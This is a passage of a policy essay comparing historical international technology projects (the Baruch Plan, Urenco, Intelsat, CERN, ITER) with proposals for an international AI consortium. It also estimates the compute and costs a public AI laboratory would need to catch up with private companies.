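President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American plan. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and rewrote parts of the plan. He presented the revised version on 14 June 1946 at the first meeting of the twelve-member United Nations Atomic Energy Commission.

The biggest addition was punishment. In the speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" for countries that broke the rules. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could each veto action by the UN Security Council, and Baruch wanted to remove that veto for atomic violations. His reason was the need for speed, since a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in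 secret.

Baruch also said the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working and penalties were in place. The consultants had left the date to negotiation rather than offering anything quicker, and had assured Washington that the United States would still be ahead if the plan collapsed partway.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the Baruch Plan called for a survey of Soviet resources as a first step, with nothing comparable from the American side, so Washington could collect the information and then abandon the plan. They quote Henry Wallace, Truman's Secretary of Commerce, who objected that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, its secrecy about its research and about its uranium, and that the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

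The Soviet diplomat Andrei Gromyko responded five days later by proposing almost the reverse order. Countries would first sign a convention outlawing atomic weapons. According to a newspaper report of the time, *Russian Views on Atomic Energy*, they would destroy existing stocks within three months and pass laws to punish violators within six.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Soviet proposal |
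|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority owns or manages them | Stay in national hands |
| Checks on countries | Built into the Authority's own work | Much the same, starting with a survey of raw materials | A committee would work out the methods later |
| Penalties | None specified | Fixed in advance, with no veto | Set by each country's own laws; the veto stays |
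| American bombs | Given up at a date to be negotiated | Given up once control works | Destroyed within three months |

The Soviet proposal would have disarmed the United States, the only country with any bombs, in exchange for a promise. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972) quotes a historian who said Gromyko's proposals "really constituted no plan at all". Moscow later made some concessions. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from Stalin's files which show that he approved a call for permanent inspection bodies in November 1946. These would have come under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

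At the end of December, ten of the Commission's members approved a report based largely on the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan also needed the Security Council's approval, which it never received. Negotiators produced two more reports, and in the second they admitted that they had reached an impasse. The General Assembly suspended the talks in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet bomb test.

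### Was the design to blame?

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. Stalin had started a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't either. Many officials in Washington expected the American monopoly to last for years and to be useful in diplomacy. By the middle of 1946, in Zaidi and Dafoe's account, both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda.

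Some of the blame belongs to the plan's design and to how the Americans handled it. Wu faults them for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union needed. Fighting over the veto was a particularly bad choice. Time's *International Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates who applauded Baruch's speech were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic". The clause would have achieved little anyway, as Wallace and others pointed out, because if a great power broke the treaty, other countries could act against it, or go to war, without the Security Council's permission. But Baruch had told the American public that the clause was essential, which left him little room to drop it.

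Even a more flexible negotiator would have struggled to agree on inspections, because any thorough enough to reassure Washington would have exposed more Soviet military secrets than Stalin could tolerate. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better policymaking would have produced an agreement. They think it would have taken radically different circumstances, such as two powers of roughly equal strength, or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status, perhaps if Stalin had died in 1945. The politics therefore deserve most of the blame, though Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side than the American one.

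If Stalin's determination was the main reason for failure, an AI consortium might succeed with less hostile governments. They would still have to settle who gives up what first, because the country in the lead would want to verify its rivals' restraint before sharing anything, and the rivals would want a share before letting inspectors in. The consultants' plan sensibly handled part of this problem by releasing information in stages. Acheson's committee estimated that what the United States had to reveal just to start talks might shorten another country's five-year bomb programme by as much as a year, and thought the risk worth taking.

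Secrecy hurt the Americans' own planning too. In January 1946, one group of military planners assumed the United States had 196 atomic bombs when it had about seven. Zaidi and Dafoe add that the scientists who might have improved the plan for international control spent much of that year fighting over who should run atomic energy at home. Both problems could easily recur with AI. A government may not know what its own companies' unreleased models can do, and the people who would draft a treaty are often also arguing about domestic regulation.

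Campaigners and bloggers have drawn lessons for AI. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* attributes the failure to countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even when doing so would benefit everyone, and calls for new agreements to make this easier. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a single powerful monopoly may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Governments later settled for something like the latter. The IAEA never owned the world's uranium, and under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 countries without the bomb renounced it in exchange for access to peaceful nuclear technology.

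### Urenco and the stolen centrifuge

The most successful joint nuclear business is Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany created under a treaty signed at Almelo in 1970. It enriches uranium in centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to separate the lighter atoms from the heavier ones. Power stations typically use uranium in which 3% to 5% of the atoms are the lighter kind, while bombs usually need about 90%. The same machines can produce both, so the consultants of 1946 would have put a plant like this under the Authority.

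Urenco supplies enriched uranium to power companies in many countries. It has plants in its three founding states (Britain, Germany and the Netherlands) and one in New Mexico. A committee of the three governments supervises security and decides where the technology may go. IAEA inspectors check the European plants, alongside EU nuclear inspectors in Germany and the Netherlands and a national regulator in Britain.

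None of Urenco's founders gave up enrichment by joining. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands merged their national programmes because development was expensive and the United States dominated the supply of enriched uranium in the West. Britain already had nuclear weapons. The other two never built any, but both had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and relied on American protection, so it's hard to credit Urenco with their restraint. Urenco is a better precedent for a partnership of middle-ranking AI powers trying to catch up than for a consortium paired with a ban on national development.

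It also suffered one of the most damaging thefts of nuclear technology. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, joined a Dutch subcontractor of the project in 1972. In 1974 he spent about two weeks at the Almelo plant, translating German centrifuge documents into Dutch. He left for Pakistan at the end of 1975 with designs and the names of suppliers, which Pakistan used to build the plant that enriched uranium for its first bombs. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

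The leak from Urenco came from Khan, an employee of a contractor, rather than from a member government. Sharing the technology created the opening, because the Dutch needed somebody to translate their German partners' documents. When a Dutch court convicted Khan in his absence in 1983, the designs had been in Pakistan for more than seven years. An appeal court later overturned the verdict on procedural grounds.

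Urenco's present arrangements are stricter. The New Mexico plant and a French plant use its technology as a "black box", so the host country gets the enriched uranium but not the centrifuge designs. This is close to selling access to an AI model while keeping its weights secret. The arrangement works partly because France and the United States already have nuclear weapons and have little reason to break the seals.

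### Guaranteed fuel

Countries that don't enrich uranium depend on those that do, and a government might build its own plant for fear that a supplier will cut it off. In 2004, with Khan's sales exposed and Iran building centrifuges, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, asked a group of experts whether sharing could remove that reason to build one. Their February 2005 report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, set out options that ranged in ambition from long-term contracts and supply guarantees backed by the IAEA to jointly owned plants.

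The experts judged the options by whether they would guarantee supply and whether they would hinder the spread of weapons, and saw that these aims could conflict. A plant with staff from several countries is harder to misuse secretly, but it teaches more people how to enrich uranium. Since they found no legal basis for making countries join, every option was voluntary. ElBaradei went further and called for a five-year pause in building new enrichment plants, but governments did not adopt one.

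Eurodif, a French-led enrichment company, shows why a promise of fuel may not be enough. It kept its plant and technology in France, and its foreign partners invested in exchange for fuel. In the 1970s Iran acquired an indirect stake of about 10% and lent $1 billion towards the project. After the revolution of 1979 the French and Iranian governments disputed the investment, and Iran never received any enriched uranium from the plant. Iranian officials have used this ever since to argue that their country must enrich its own uranium.

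The IAEA eventually created a nuclear fuel reserve that no single supplier controls. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett in 2006 on condition that governments contributed $100 million, and they did. The reserve opened in Kazakhstan in 2017 and received its fuel two years later. It holds about 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to fill one large reactor. A country that is complying with IAEA safeguards may buy from it at market prices if political events interrupt the country's supply.

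No country is known to have drawn on the IAEA's fuel bank, though it could still be useful as insurance. The bank does not require customers to give up enrichment, and no government has said that it gave up enrichment because of the bank. The closest case is the United Arab Emirates, which donated $10 million to the bank and promised not to enrich uranium in a 2009 agreement with the United States. It made that promise before the IAEA approved the bank, and mainly in exchange for American nuclear cooperation. Iran kept enriching uranium even after Russia offered it a jointly owned enrichment plant on Russian soil.

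The commercial fuel market has probably prevented more enrichment than any of these schemes. About thirty countries have nuclear power stations, and fewer than half of them enrich uranium, largely because buying fuel is cheaper and suppliers have been reliable. A consortium might get a similar result by selling AI so cheaply that few countries bothered to build their own, but that would do little to restrain a government that wanted AI for military power or didn't trust the seller.

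### Where AI differs

The planners of 1946 could focus on controlling uranium, because nobody can make a nuclear bomb without it or a material made with its help, and workable deposits are limited enough to survey. Inspectors can weigh enriched uranium, and the IAEA is concerned by the loss of as little as 25 kilograms of the weapons-relevant kind. Officials can also count AI chips, but better algorithms keep reducing the number needed to reach a given capability, whereas no discovery has removed the need for uranium.

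Software is also easier to copy. Pakistan needed years of work and equipment from across Europe to turn Khan's stolen drawings into weapons-grade uranium, while a thief with a model's weights and enough chips could use the model the same day. A supplier of reactor fuel keeps some influence over its customers because they have to come back for more. Model weights never run out, so a consortium would have that influence only if it sold hosted access rather than the weights themselves.

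Spreading facilities among countries would also offer less protection with AI than with nuclear technology. Zaidi and Dafoe note that extra nuclear weapons add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack, and that there is no visible point at which further advances in AI would similarly stop mattering. The consultants could therefore accept an outcome in which countries seized their plants and remained roughly equal. With AI, a country that seized a data centre a few months before the others might use the model to pull further ahead. Governments may also not agree that the worst risks of AI exist, because these are still partly theoretical, whereas everyone at the 1946 talks knew what had happened to Hiroshima.

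The last difference is who owns the technology. In 1946 the American government owned the bombs, the factories and the secrets, and there was almost no commercial nuclear industry to object. Urenco's founders pooled their centrifuges before any of them had a large business to protect. Private companies lead in AI, as Zaidi and Dafoe observed in 2021, and they earn money from the models a consortium would need. A government making Baruch's offer today would first have to buy those companies' technology, take it by law or forbid them to develop it further.

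## What do CERN, Intelsat and ITER show?

Governments have also pooled expensive technologies that had little to do with bombs. Writers on AI often cite CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva; Intelsat, which ran the first global network of communications satellites; and ITER, a fusion experiment under construction in southern France. All three got much further than the Atomic Development Authority proposed in 1946, but their members gave up much less to join.

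### CERN

European countries wanted to rebuild their science after the Second World War, but none could easily afford the largest particle accelerators alone. Kowarski's *An account of the origin and beginnings of CERN* reproduces the early documents, starting with a message from the French physicist Louis de Broglie to a 1949 conference in Lausanne. UNESCO passed a resolution the next year, and governments set up a planning council in 1952. They agreed on the founding convention in July 1953, and it came into force in September 1954. The first accelerator started work in 1957, eight years after de Broglie's message.

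Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), the laboratory "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Members may withhold information if they think sharing it would harm their security. Staff may not take instructions from any government.

Each CERN member has one vote. A simple majority settles most questions, but approving a budget requires two thirds of the members voting, and admitting a new country requires all of them. Contributions depend on national income, and the council resets them every three years. A country that pays a fifth of the budget has the same vote as one that pays a hundredth. Members that fall about two years behind on their payments lose their vote.

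CERN's convention does not stop members from building their own accelerators. If anything, it restricts CERN, which has to try to avoid duplicating work in its members' national laboratories. West Germany went on to build large accelerators in Hamburg.

CERN now has the world's most powerful collider because nobody else has paid for a bigger one. The United States started one in Texas, but Congress cancelled it in 1993 after the estimated cost passed $10 billion. This kind of monopoly doesn't require inspectors, but it only works when the machine costs more than anyone outside is willing to spend. That isn't true of frontier AI models, which several companies already pay to train.

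### Which parts of CERN would suit AI?

The Chatham House essay on a "CERN for AI" considers a research institute for AI safety rather than a laboratory with a monopoly, and finds several of CERN's features worth copying. The institute would need its own computers, as CERN has its own accelerators. A treaty would give it legal immunities and direct government funding, making it less exposed to political pressure than a national laboratory. One vote per state would make it harder for a single country or large company to capture it.

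The essay is more doubtful about the science. CERN mostly does pure physics, while AI safety also involves values and effects on society. Some risks appear only when people use a system for a particular purpose. The institute would depend on companies for access to models, and it might struggle to hire researchers. They might not want to work somewhere that was always behind, and might learn more about the risks by staying close to the companies' engineers. Chatham House adds that rivalry between the United States and China makes a new international body harder to start than it was after the Second World War, and warns that the institute might be too expensive, too cumbersome or unnecessary.

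A consortium with a monopoly would avoid some of these problems, because it would own the leading models and its staff wouldn't be behind researchers elsewhere. But it would lack the features that made CERN easy to agree on. It couldn't publish its methods without helping people break the ban, and it couldn't promise to have no concern with military matters, since a model that finds flaws in software is useful to any army.

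CERN's voting rule would also be hard to copy. If the nine founders of "Intelsat for AGI" adopted CERN's rules, the United States would have one vote in nine and would pay roughly 60% of the bill, going by the size of the nine economies. European governments could accept equal votes at CERN because nobody expected particle physics to change the balance of power between them.

A joint AI laboratory could be running sooner than the Large Hadron Collider was, which more than 10,000 scientists and engineers worked on over a decade. AI chips are modular, so the laboratory could start with a few thousand and add more as they arrived, although Chatham House notes that the chips are in short supply.

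### Intelsat under American control

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains why the United States created Intelsat with other countries when it could have built the system alone. Two days after Yuri Gagarin's flight in April 1961, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. The country was behind in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites, and a network that served poor countries would win it friends in the Cold War.

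The likely alternative to Intelsat was a private monopoly. AT&T, which handled almost all international telephone calls from the United States, had told regulators in 1960 that it planned its own satellite system. Most of its traffic was with Europe, so it had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. In 1962 Congress instead created COMSAT, a private company with a mandate to build a global system with other nations. AT&T lost its own project but could buy into COMSAT, where telephone and telegraph companies got half the shares and six of the fifteen board seats.

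European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realized they didn't have the technology. They negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on bringing in Canada, Australia and Japan to balance the Europeans, and kept the talks away from the United Nations.

The result is in the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), which governments began signing in August 1964. They estimated the cost at $200 million, or around $2 billion in today's money, far less than a leading AI company now spends in a year. Each member had a quota, based on its expected use, that fixed both its share of the cost and its votes:

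| Members in 1964 | Quota |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0% |
| Britain | 8.4% |
| France and West Germany | 6.1% each |
| Other European members | 9.9% together |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5% together |

Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the votes of the United States, the largest member, plus another 12.5 points. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points between them, so the United States needed at least one European partner. If members hadn't agreed after 60 days, the extra points needed fell to 8.5 for some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites. The Europeans could then delay the project but couldn't stop it.

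Newcomers could take up to 17% of the votes, which would reduce everyone else's in proportion. The American share could then fall from 61.0% to 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83), still a majority. Forethought gives the original share as 60.1%, which looks like a mistake, since the American share could then have fallen to just below half. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

Intelsat's members got satellite service and a return on their capital. They could also use inventions from the shared work for free, but only to build equipment for the system. The agreement excluded rocket inventions, so the United States shared the safest part of the technology while withholding rocket technology, which can be used to deliver nuclear warheads as well as launch satellites.

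Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. COMSAT had ordered it before the other countries signed, which is one reason the project moved so fast. Members had hoped for basic global coverage in late 1967 but reached it in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

### How the Americans lost their majority

The interim terms favoured the United States, and other members accepted them in return for a promise to negotiate new ones. Talks began in 1969. Members hoped the new terms would take effect by the start of 1970, but the interim agreement stayed in force until the new terms took effect in February 1973.

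The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971) tied each member's investment to its use of the satellites. It capped any one member at 40% of the votes on the board and divided the excess equally among the others. Substantive decisions needed the support of either at least four board members with two thirds of the votes, or all but three members, whatever their share of the votes. The United States therefore needed three allies to block a decision. COMSAT's contract to manage the system ended six years after the agreement came into force.

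Intelsat is the best evidence for MacAskill's idea of starting an AI project on provisional terms, because the United States dominated it, promised to renegotiate, and then accepted a large loss of power. But the American lead in satellites was expected to shrink, so the United States gave up influence it would probably have lost anyway. Forethought acknowledges that the American lead in AI might grow instead.

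### The limits on rival satellites

Intelsat came closer to exclusivity than CERN or ITER. The preamble to its interim agreement refers to a "single" global system, but no article forbids members from building another. The effective restriction was a 1965 US presidential order that, according to Forethought, prohibited launching non-Intelsat communications satellites from the United States. At the time, no other Western country had a rocket that could put such a satellite into a useful orbit.

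The United States controlled its allies' access to launch rockets, much as the United States, the Netherlands and Taiwan control the supply of advanced chips. This control worked for about as long as the allies had no alternative. France and West Germany had to ask for an American rocket to launch their *Symphonie* satellite in 1974, and the United States agreed on condition that they didn't use the satellite commercially. European governments resented the condition, and it strengthened the case for building their own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979, fourteen years after the American order. Export controls on AI chips could likewise encourage other countries to develop their own chip industries, as Belfield concedes.

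The 1971 Intelsat agreement allowed members to set up separate satellite systems after consultation. A member that wanted a separate international system had to tell Intelsat first, so that the members could check for technical conflicts and "significant economic harm" to the shared system. Intelsat then had six months to respond, but it could only make recommendations. A separate domestic system needed only a technical check. The agreement did not cover satellites used solely for national security, and any member could leave with three months' notice.

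An AI ban on these terms would be useless, because a government could label its frontier project a national security programme, or hear the objections and proceed anyway. The terms suited satellites because a rival network threatened Intelsat's income but didn't endanger lives.

Countries began competing with Intelsat by launching domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional systems in the 1980s. President Reagan allowed American companies to compete in 1984, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of the telephone traffic in the 1990s. Intelsat had to charge everyone the same rate for the same service, so when competition forced it to cut prices on busy routes between rich countries, poor countries got the lower price too. This was one reason the rich members lost interest. With the Cold War over, the United States also no longer needed poor countries' goodwill. The members privatized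 Intelsat in 2001.

The consortium would face the same difficulty if it sold AI cheaply to poor countries. Exclusivity would protect the profits that fund these low prices, but it would also give richer members a lasting reason to want the ban lifted.

### What MacAskill and Hadshar conclude

MacAskill and Hadshar think Intelsat shows that several countries can build a commercially and strategically important technology together, and that both the leader and its allies can do better than if the leader acts alone. They also think a small group can agree quickly if it leaves the hardest questions for later, and that weighted votes can give the leader control while its allies keep some influence. They don't claim that an international AGI project is a good idea, or that Intelsat is a better model than CERN.

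They also think a joint project can steer how a technology develops. AT&T was working on satellites in medium orbits, which move across the sky and need expensive ground stations to follow them. The US government wanted satellites in geostationary orbit, which stay above the same point on the equator, so that poor countries and soldiers in the field could use simpler equipment. Intelsat chose the geostationary design. This is a good example of a government changing which version of a technology comes first, although Congress could probably have done it without foreign partners by putting conditions on AT&T's licence.

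Forethought accepts four differences between satellites and AGI:

- The benefits of AGI could be far larger. The paper cites estimates of $23 billion for the satellite communications market and over $600 billion for AI.
- AGI would matter much more to armies and intelligence services.
- Governments developed much of the early satellite technology, while private companies lead in AI.
- The United States depends on its allies for AI chips, whereas it was far ahead of them in satellites.

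MacAskill and Hadshar don't think any of these problems is fatal. They argue that larger benefits should make a deal easier, because even a small share would be worth a lot, and that the United States has a reason to include its allies because it depends on them. They would protect military secrets by keeping the membership small, perhaps just the Five Eyes countries at first.

The size of the benefits should cause more concern, because larger benefits also make it more tempting for a member to leave and take everything. Intelsat is decent evidence that allies will join an American-led project, but weak evidence that they will give up a technology they could build themselves, because in 1964 they couldn't build communications satellites.

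### ITER

ITER includes countries that would not have joined an American-led consortium. Its members are the EU, China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They want to show that fusion, the process that powers the sun, can produce useful energy on Earth. The experiment is so large and uncertain that each preferred to share the cost. The idea came out of talks between Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985, and the members signed the founding agreement in 2006.

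As ITER's host, Europe pays almost half the construction costs, and the other six members share the rest equally (ITER, 2026). Votes are roughly proportional to contributions, but the most important decisions, such as the budget and changes to the cost shares, need every member's agreement.

ITER's members contribute largely by making parts. The chamber that will hold the hot fuel has nine sectors, of which Europe makes five and South Korea four. World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026) reported in October that European firms had finished the last of theirs. Dividing the work this way lets every member's industry learn to build fusion machines. But factories on different continents have to make enormous parts that fit together, and a problem with one supplier can delay everyone. The total cost is also hard to state because each member pays for its own parts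 at its own prices.

The official figures are poor. In 2018 the EU's auditors found that the project was already 15 years late and that construction costs had risen by 82% since 2010, as Research Professional News (2018) reported. Six years later the managers proposed another new schedule:

| | 2016 schedule | 2024 schedule |
|---|---|---|
| First operation | 2025, as a brief test | 2034 or 2035, with a more complete machine |
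| Start of experiments with the full fusion fuel | 2035 | 2039 |
| End of the project | 2042 | 2059 |
| Europe's estimated cost | €21.6 billion | €25.8 billion |

The cost figures, which come from the European Court of Auditors and are in 2024 prices, show a rise of about 19%. The delay to first operation overstates the setback, because the managers dropped a mostly symbolic test and will start with more of the machine in place. The start of experiments with the full fuel, a mixture of two forms of hydrogen, is a fairer comparison. It has slipped by four years, from the date in World Nuclear News' *ITER's proposed new timeline* to the one in Physics World. Members will still have waited 33 years for those experiments after signing the agreement.

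The auditors point out that the members' agreement expires in 2042, only three years after those experiments begin, and that any member could refuse to extend it. The members use the new schedule as a working plan but haven't formally approved it. If an AI consortium had a fixed expiry date, its members could also refuse an extension unless they won concessions, at a time when the laboratory might have a very powerful model.

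ITER has gone better recently. Workers installed the sixth of the machine's nine main modules in July 2026, almost six months ahead of the new schedule, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). ITER (2025) also reported that spending was below plan.

Delays like these would hurt a consortium in a way that they haven't hurt ITER, because ITER's members can continue their own fusion research while they wait, and several run large national programmes. If AI companies had closed their frontier projects in return for a laboratory that then slipped by a decade, support for the ban would probably collapse before the laboratory was ready. The consortium could avoid some of the delay by taking contributions in money, as CERN mostly does, and buying from whoever offers the best equipment. Intelsat made a sensible compromise by spreading contracts among its members only when their bids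 were about equally good.

ITER's best result so far may be political. Russia still has a role in the project, according to Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026), even though the EU has imposed heavy sanctions on Russia since the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. CERN suspended Russia's observer status within weeks of the invasion, but at ITER Russia is a full member and makes parts that the other members would have to replace.

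### Military value and a clear lead

| | CERN | Intelsat | ITER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why states pooled | Accelerators cost too much for one country | American diplomacy; allies wanted access | Fusion is expensive and uncertain |
| Who paid | Members, by national income | Members, by use | Europe almost half; six others equally |
| Who decided | One vote per state | American majority until 1973, then a 40% cap | Votes by contribution; unanimity on major issues |
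| What members shared | Published results | Service, profits and some inventions | Manufacturing work and results |
| Time from proposal to operation | 8 years | 4 years; 8 for global coverage | About 50 years |
| What it produced | Discoveries such as the Higgs boson; the World Wide Web | Global satellite service | A machine still under construction |
| Limits on rivals | None | American launch ban, then consultation | None |

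CERN and ITER both depended on their research having little military value. That let CERN publish everything and give small countries equal votes, and it lets China, Russia and the United States build ITER together while they prepare for war with each other. Neither project had a dominant member that could have done the work faster alone. The two projects are good precedents for sharing safety research that is safe to publish, but they don't show that rivals would share a technology that could decide a war.

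Intelsat depended on a clear American lead. Its members could keep military uses of satellites separate from the shared project, because armies launched their own satellites and the United States sold launches without sharing its rockets. Military and civilian uses of a general AI model are harder to separate, since the same weights can help a company write software and help an army break into it. The nearest equivalent to selling launches would be selling hosted access to the model.

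The United States and its allies have a lead in chips that resembles the old lead in rockets. But the Soviet Union also had rockets, and in 1971 it set up a rival network called Intersputnik. The Soviet system was small and did Intelsat very little harm, so Intelsat's members could ignore it, but an AI consortium couldn't safely ignore a Chinese AI system.

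## Could a publicly run consortium keep pace with private companies?

Intelsat could take five years to cover the globe because nobody else in the West had the rockets to launch a rival network. A public AI laboratory would face competition from the start, from companies that already train frontier models and spend more every year. It would have to catch up while those companies kept advancing, unless governments capped development outside the laboratory. Under a cap, the companies would stop advancing and the consortium could choose its own pace.

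A simple model shows how much this matters. Let F be the leading company's effective compute and C the consortium's. If the company multiplies its effective compute by *f* each year and the consortium multiplies its own by *c*, the consortium catches up after

t = ln(F / C) / ln(c / f) years

Suppose the consortium has a tenth of the company's chips and its methods are two years old, which puts it behind by another factor of eight at the past rate of progress. F is then 80 times C. Suppose also that the consortium grows tenfold a year, which is very fast.

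| Company's growth | Time to catch up |
|---|---|
| None, because of a cap | 1.9 years |
| Fivefold a year | 6.3 years |
| Tenfold a year | Never |

The growth rates are only illustrative, but the consortium's starting position matters less than whether the company keeps growing. A cap that left out a capable country would therefore help much less.

### The money on each side

Four American companies plan to spend a total of $720–740 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026): $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. In the third quarter they spent over $210 billion, 84% more than a year earlier. Not all of this pays for training AI, because much of the equipment serves customers and Amazon also builds warehouses.

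At the third-quarter rate, the four companies spend about $2.3 billion a day. The table compares this with some public projects, using approximate exchange rates.

| Project | Cost | Time the four companies take to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| CERN | Roughly 1.3 billion Swiss francs a year | Less than a day |
| Seven planned EU "gigafactories" | About €30 billion in total | A little over two weeks |
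| CFG's proposed "CERN for AI" | €31.5 billion over three years | A little over two weeks |

The gigafactories are large computing centres for AI. The European Commission opened bidding for them in July 2026 and wants them running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). Private investors will pay part of the cost and will probably control a matching share of the computing power, so no single laboratory will get the full €30 billion worth. The schedule is also tight. At the end of November an EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up with the United States and China, as Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported, and the centres are due to open at about the end of that period.

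The companies may not be able to keep increasing their spending at this rate. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion in a year. Alphabet, Google's parent, lost almost 13% of its market value in a day after its October results. If investors lost patience, a public laboratory could narrow the gap and buy equipment cheaply, but governments would be unwise to count on that.

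### The cost of a competitive laboratory

CFG's 2024 report estimated what a European laboratory would need to compete with the leading companies by 2026. It would mainly need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips", which contain two AI chips each, at no more than five sites. CFG put the cost over three years at €13 billion for the superchips, €5 billion for connecting them, €6.5 billion for buildings and cooling, €4.5 billion for staff, €1.5 billion for energy and €1 billion for other running costs. The energy figure looks too high, since CFG's own assumptions about power use and prices imply less than €0.9 billion, but correcting it would hardly change the total.

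Leading developers don't publish what their newest models cost to train, but based on CFG's budget, a three-month training run using the whole facility would cost roughly €2.25 billion, excluding staff. If each superchip can perform 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and the laboratory gets 40% of that in practice, the run would use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly 150 times the estimate for GPT-4. Experiments and failed attempts before a successful run would cost extra.

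CFG based its numbers on companies' 2024 plans, which their spending has since far exceeded. Its proposed budget works out at €10.5 billion a year, about a fifteenth of what each of the four companies spends on average. Reddel and Pataki, who co-wrote the CFG report, correctly warned in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI* (September 2024) that catching up would become more expensive the longer the EU waited.

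A strict ban would make the laboratory far cheaper. Under MAGIC's limit, outside companies couldn't train another model even the size of GPT-4. A body with CERN's budget could afford more than a dozen training runs of that size a year, at about $78 million each. The laboratory would still be behind the companies' existing models for a while, but they couldn't legally train anything better.

### MacAskill's case for much larger runs

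Forethought's plan calls for training runs three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be, to give the project a big enough lead that it could slow down at dangerous moments and still stay ahead. Huge runs would also attract companies that want to work at the frontier. MacAskill accepts that the larger runs would bring AGI sooner, in exchange for more control over its development.

MacAskill would start fairly soon because the cost is rising. He projects that, on current trends, the largest training run will cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. A run ten times larger would then cost $10 trillion, about a third of annual US economic output, and governments could hardly agree to spend that much.

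The $1 trillion figure is probably too high, though. Costs would have to rise almost fourfold every year from GPT-4's $78 million in 2023 to reach it by 2030, whereas the four companies' capital spending grew by 84% in the past year. The projection is more plausible if it counts the full price of the data centres, which developers can reuse for later models.

The plan's limit on outside development weakens the case for spending so much. If nobody else may train above 10²⁷ FLOP without permission, a run three times that size would put the consortium well ahead of everyone who obeys the limit, and CFG's facility could complete one in about three months. The consortium would need a much bigger margin only if it faced rivals outside the agreement or expected members to cheat.

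Governments could remove some obstacles more easily than companies can. MacAskill suggests that they promise to buy a very large number of chips, so that Nvidia and its manufacturer TSMC can expand production with less financial risk. Governments could also commission power stations, waive environmental restrictions and overrule local planning. Money alone may not be enough. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plans by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering computing capacity.

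### Building, contracting or merging

Governments could obtain the ability to train frontier models in three ways.

| Method | Proposal | Main advantage | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a new laboratory | CFG | Governments choose its aims and staff | It starts behind |
| Contract existing companies | MacAskill | An experienced team can start at once | The companies may save their best work for themselves |
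| Merge existing projects | Brundage | It combines chips, researchers and secret methods | Rivals have to trust one another |

Critics of a new laboratory expect it to stay generations behind, because companies would finish their next models while it was still hiring. CFG largely agrees, and says Europe shouldn't try to beat American companies at the current way of building AI, because those companies have more experience, confidential methods developed over years and better infrastructure. It would instead fund three to ten research programmes on neglected designs, in the hope that one leads to AI people can trust.

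CFG's later blueprint also argues that the richest developer won't necessarily win, and cites DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built strong models with relatively few resources. But in its *Response to the call for evidence on a European strategy*, CFG acknowledges that DeepSeek still needed infrastructure worth billions of dollars. A new laboratory could reasonably look for a different kind of AI on a modest budget, but it would be much less likely to match the companies' general models. Without restrictions on development, its safer AI would probably have to compete with more capable products.

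Contracting with a private AI company solves the consortium's problem of starting late. However, if the contractor could still build its own frontier models, it would have to decide which project got its best researchers and newest methods, and it would own only its own project's results. If frontier development outside the consortium were restricted, the contractor would have no competing project. Governments could also demand better terms, because other companies would badly want the contract as the only legal way to continue frontier work.

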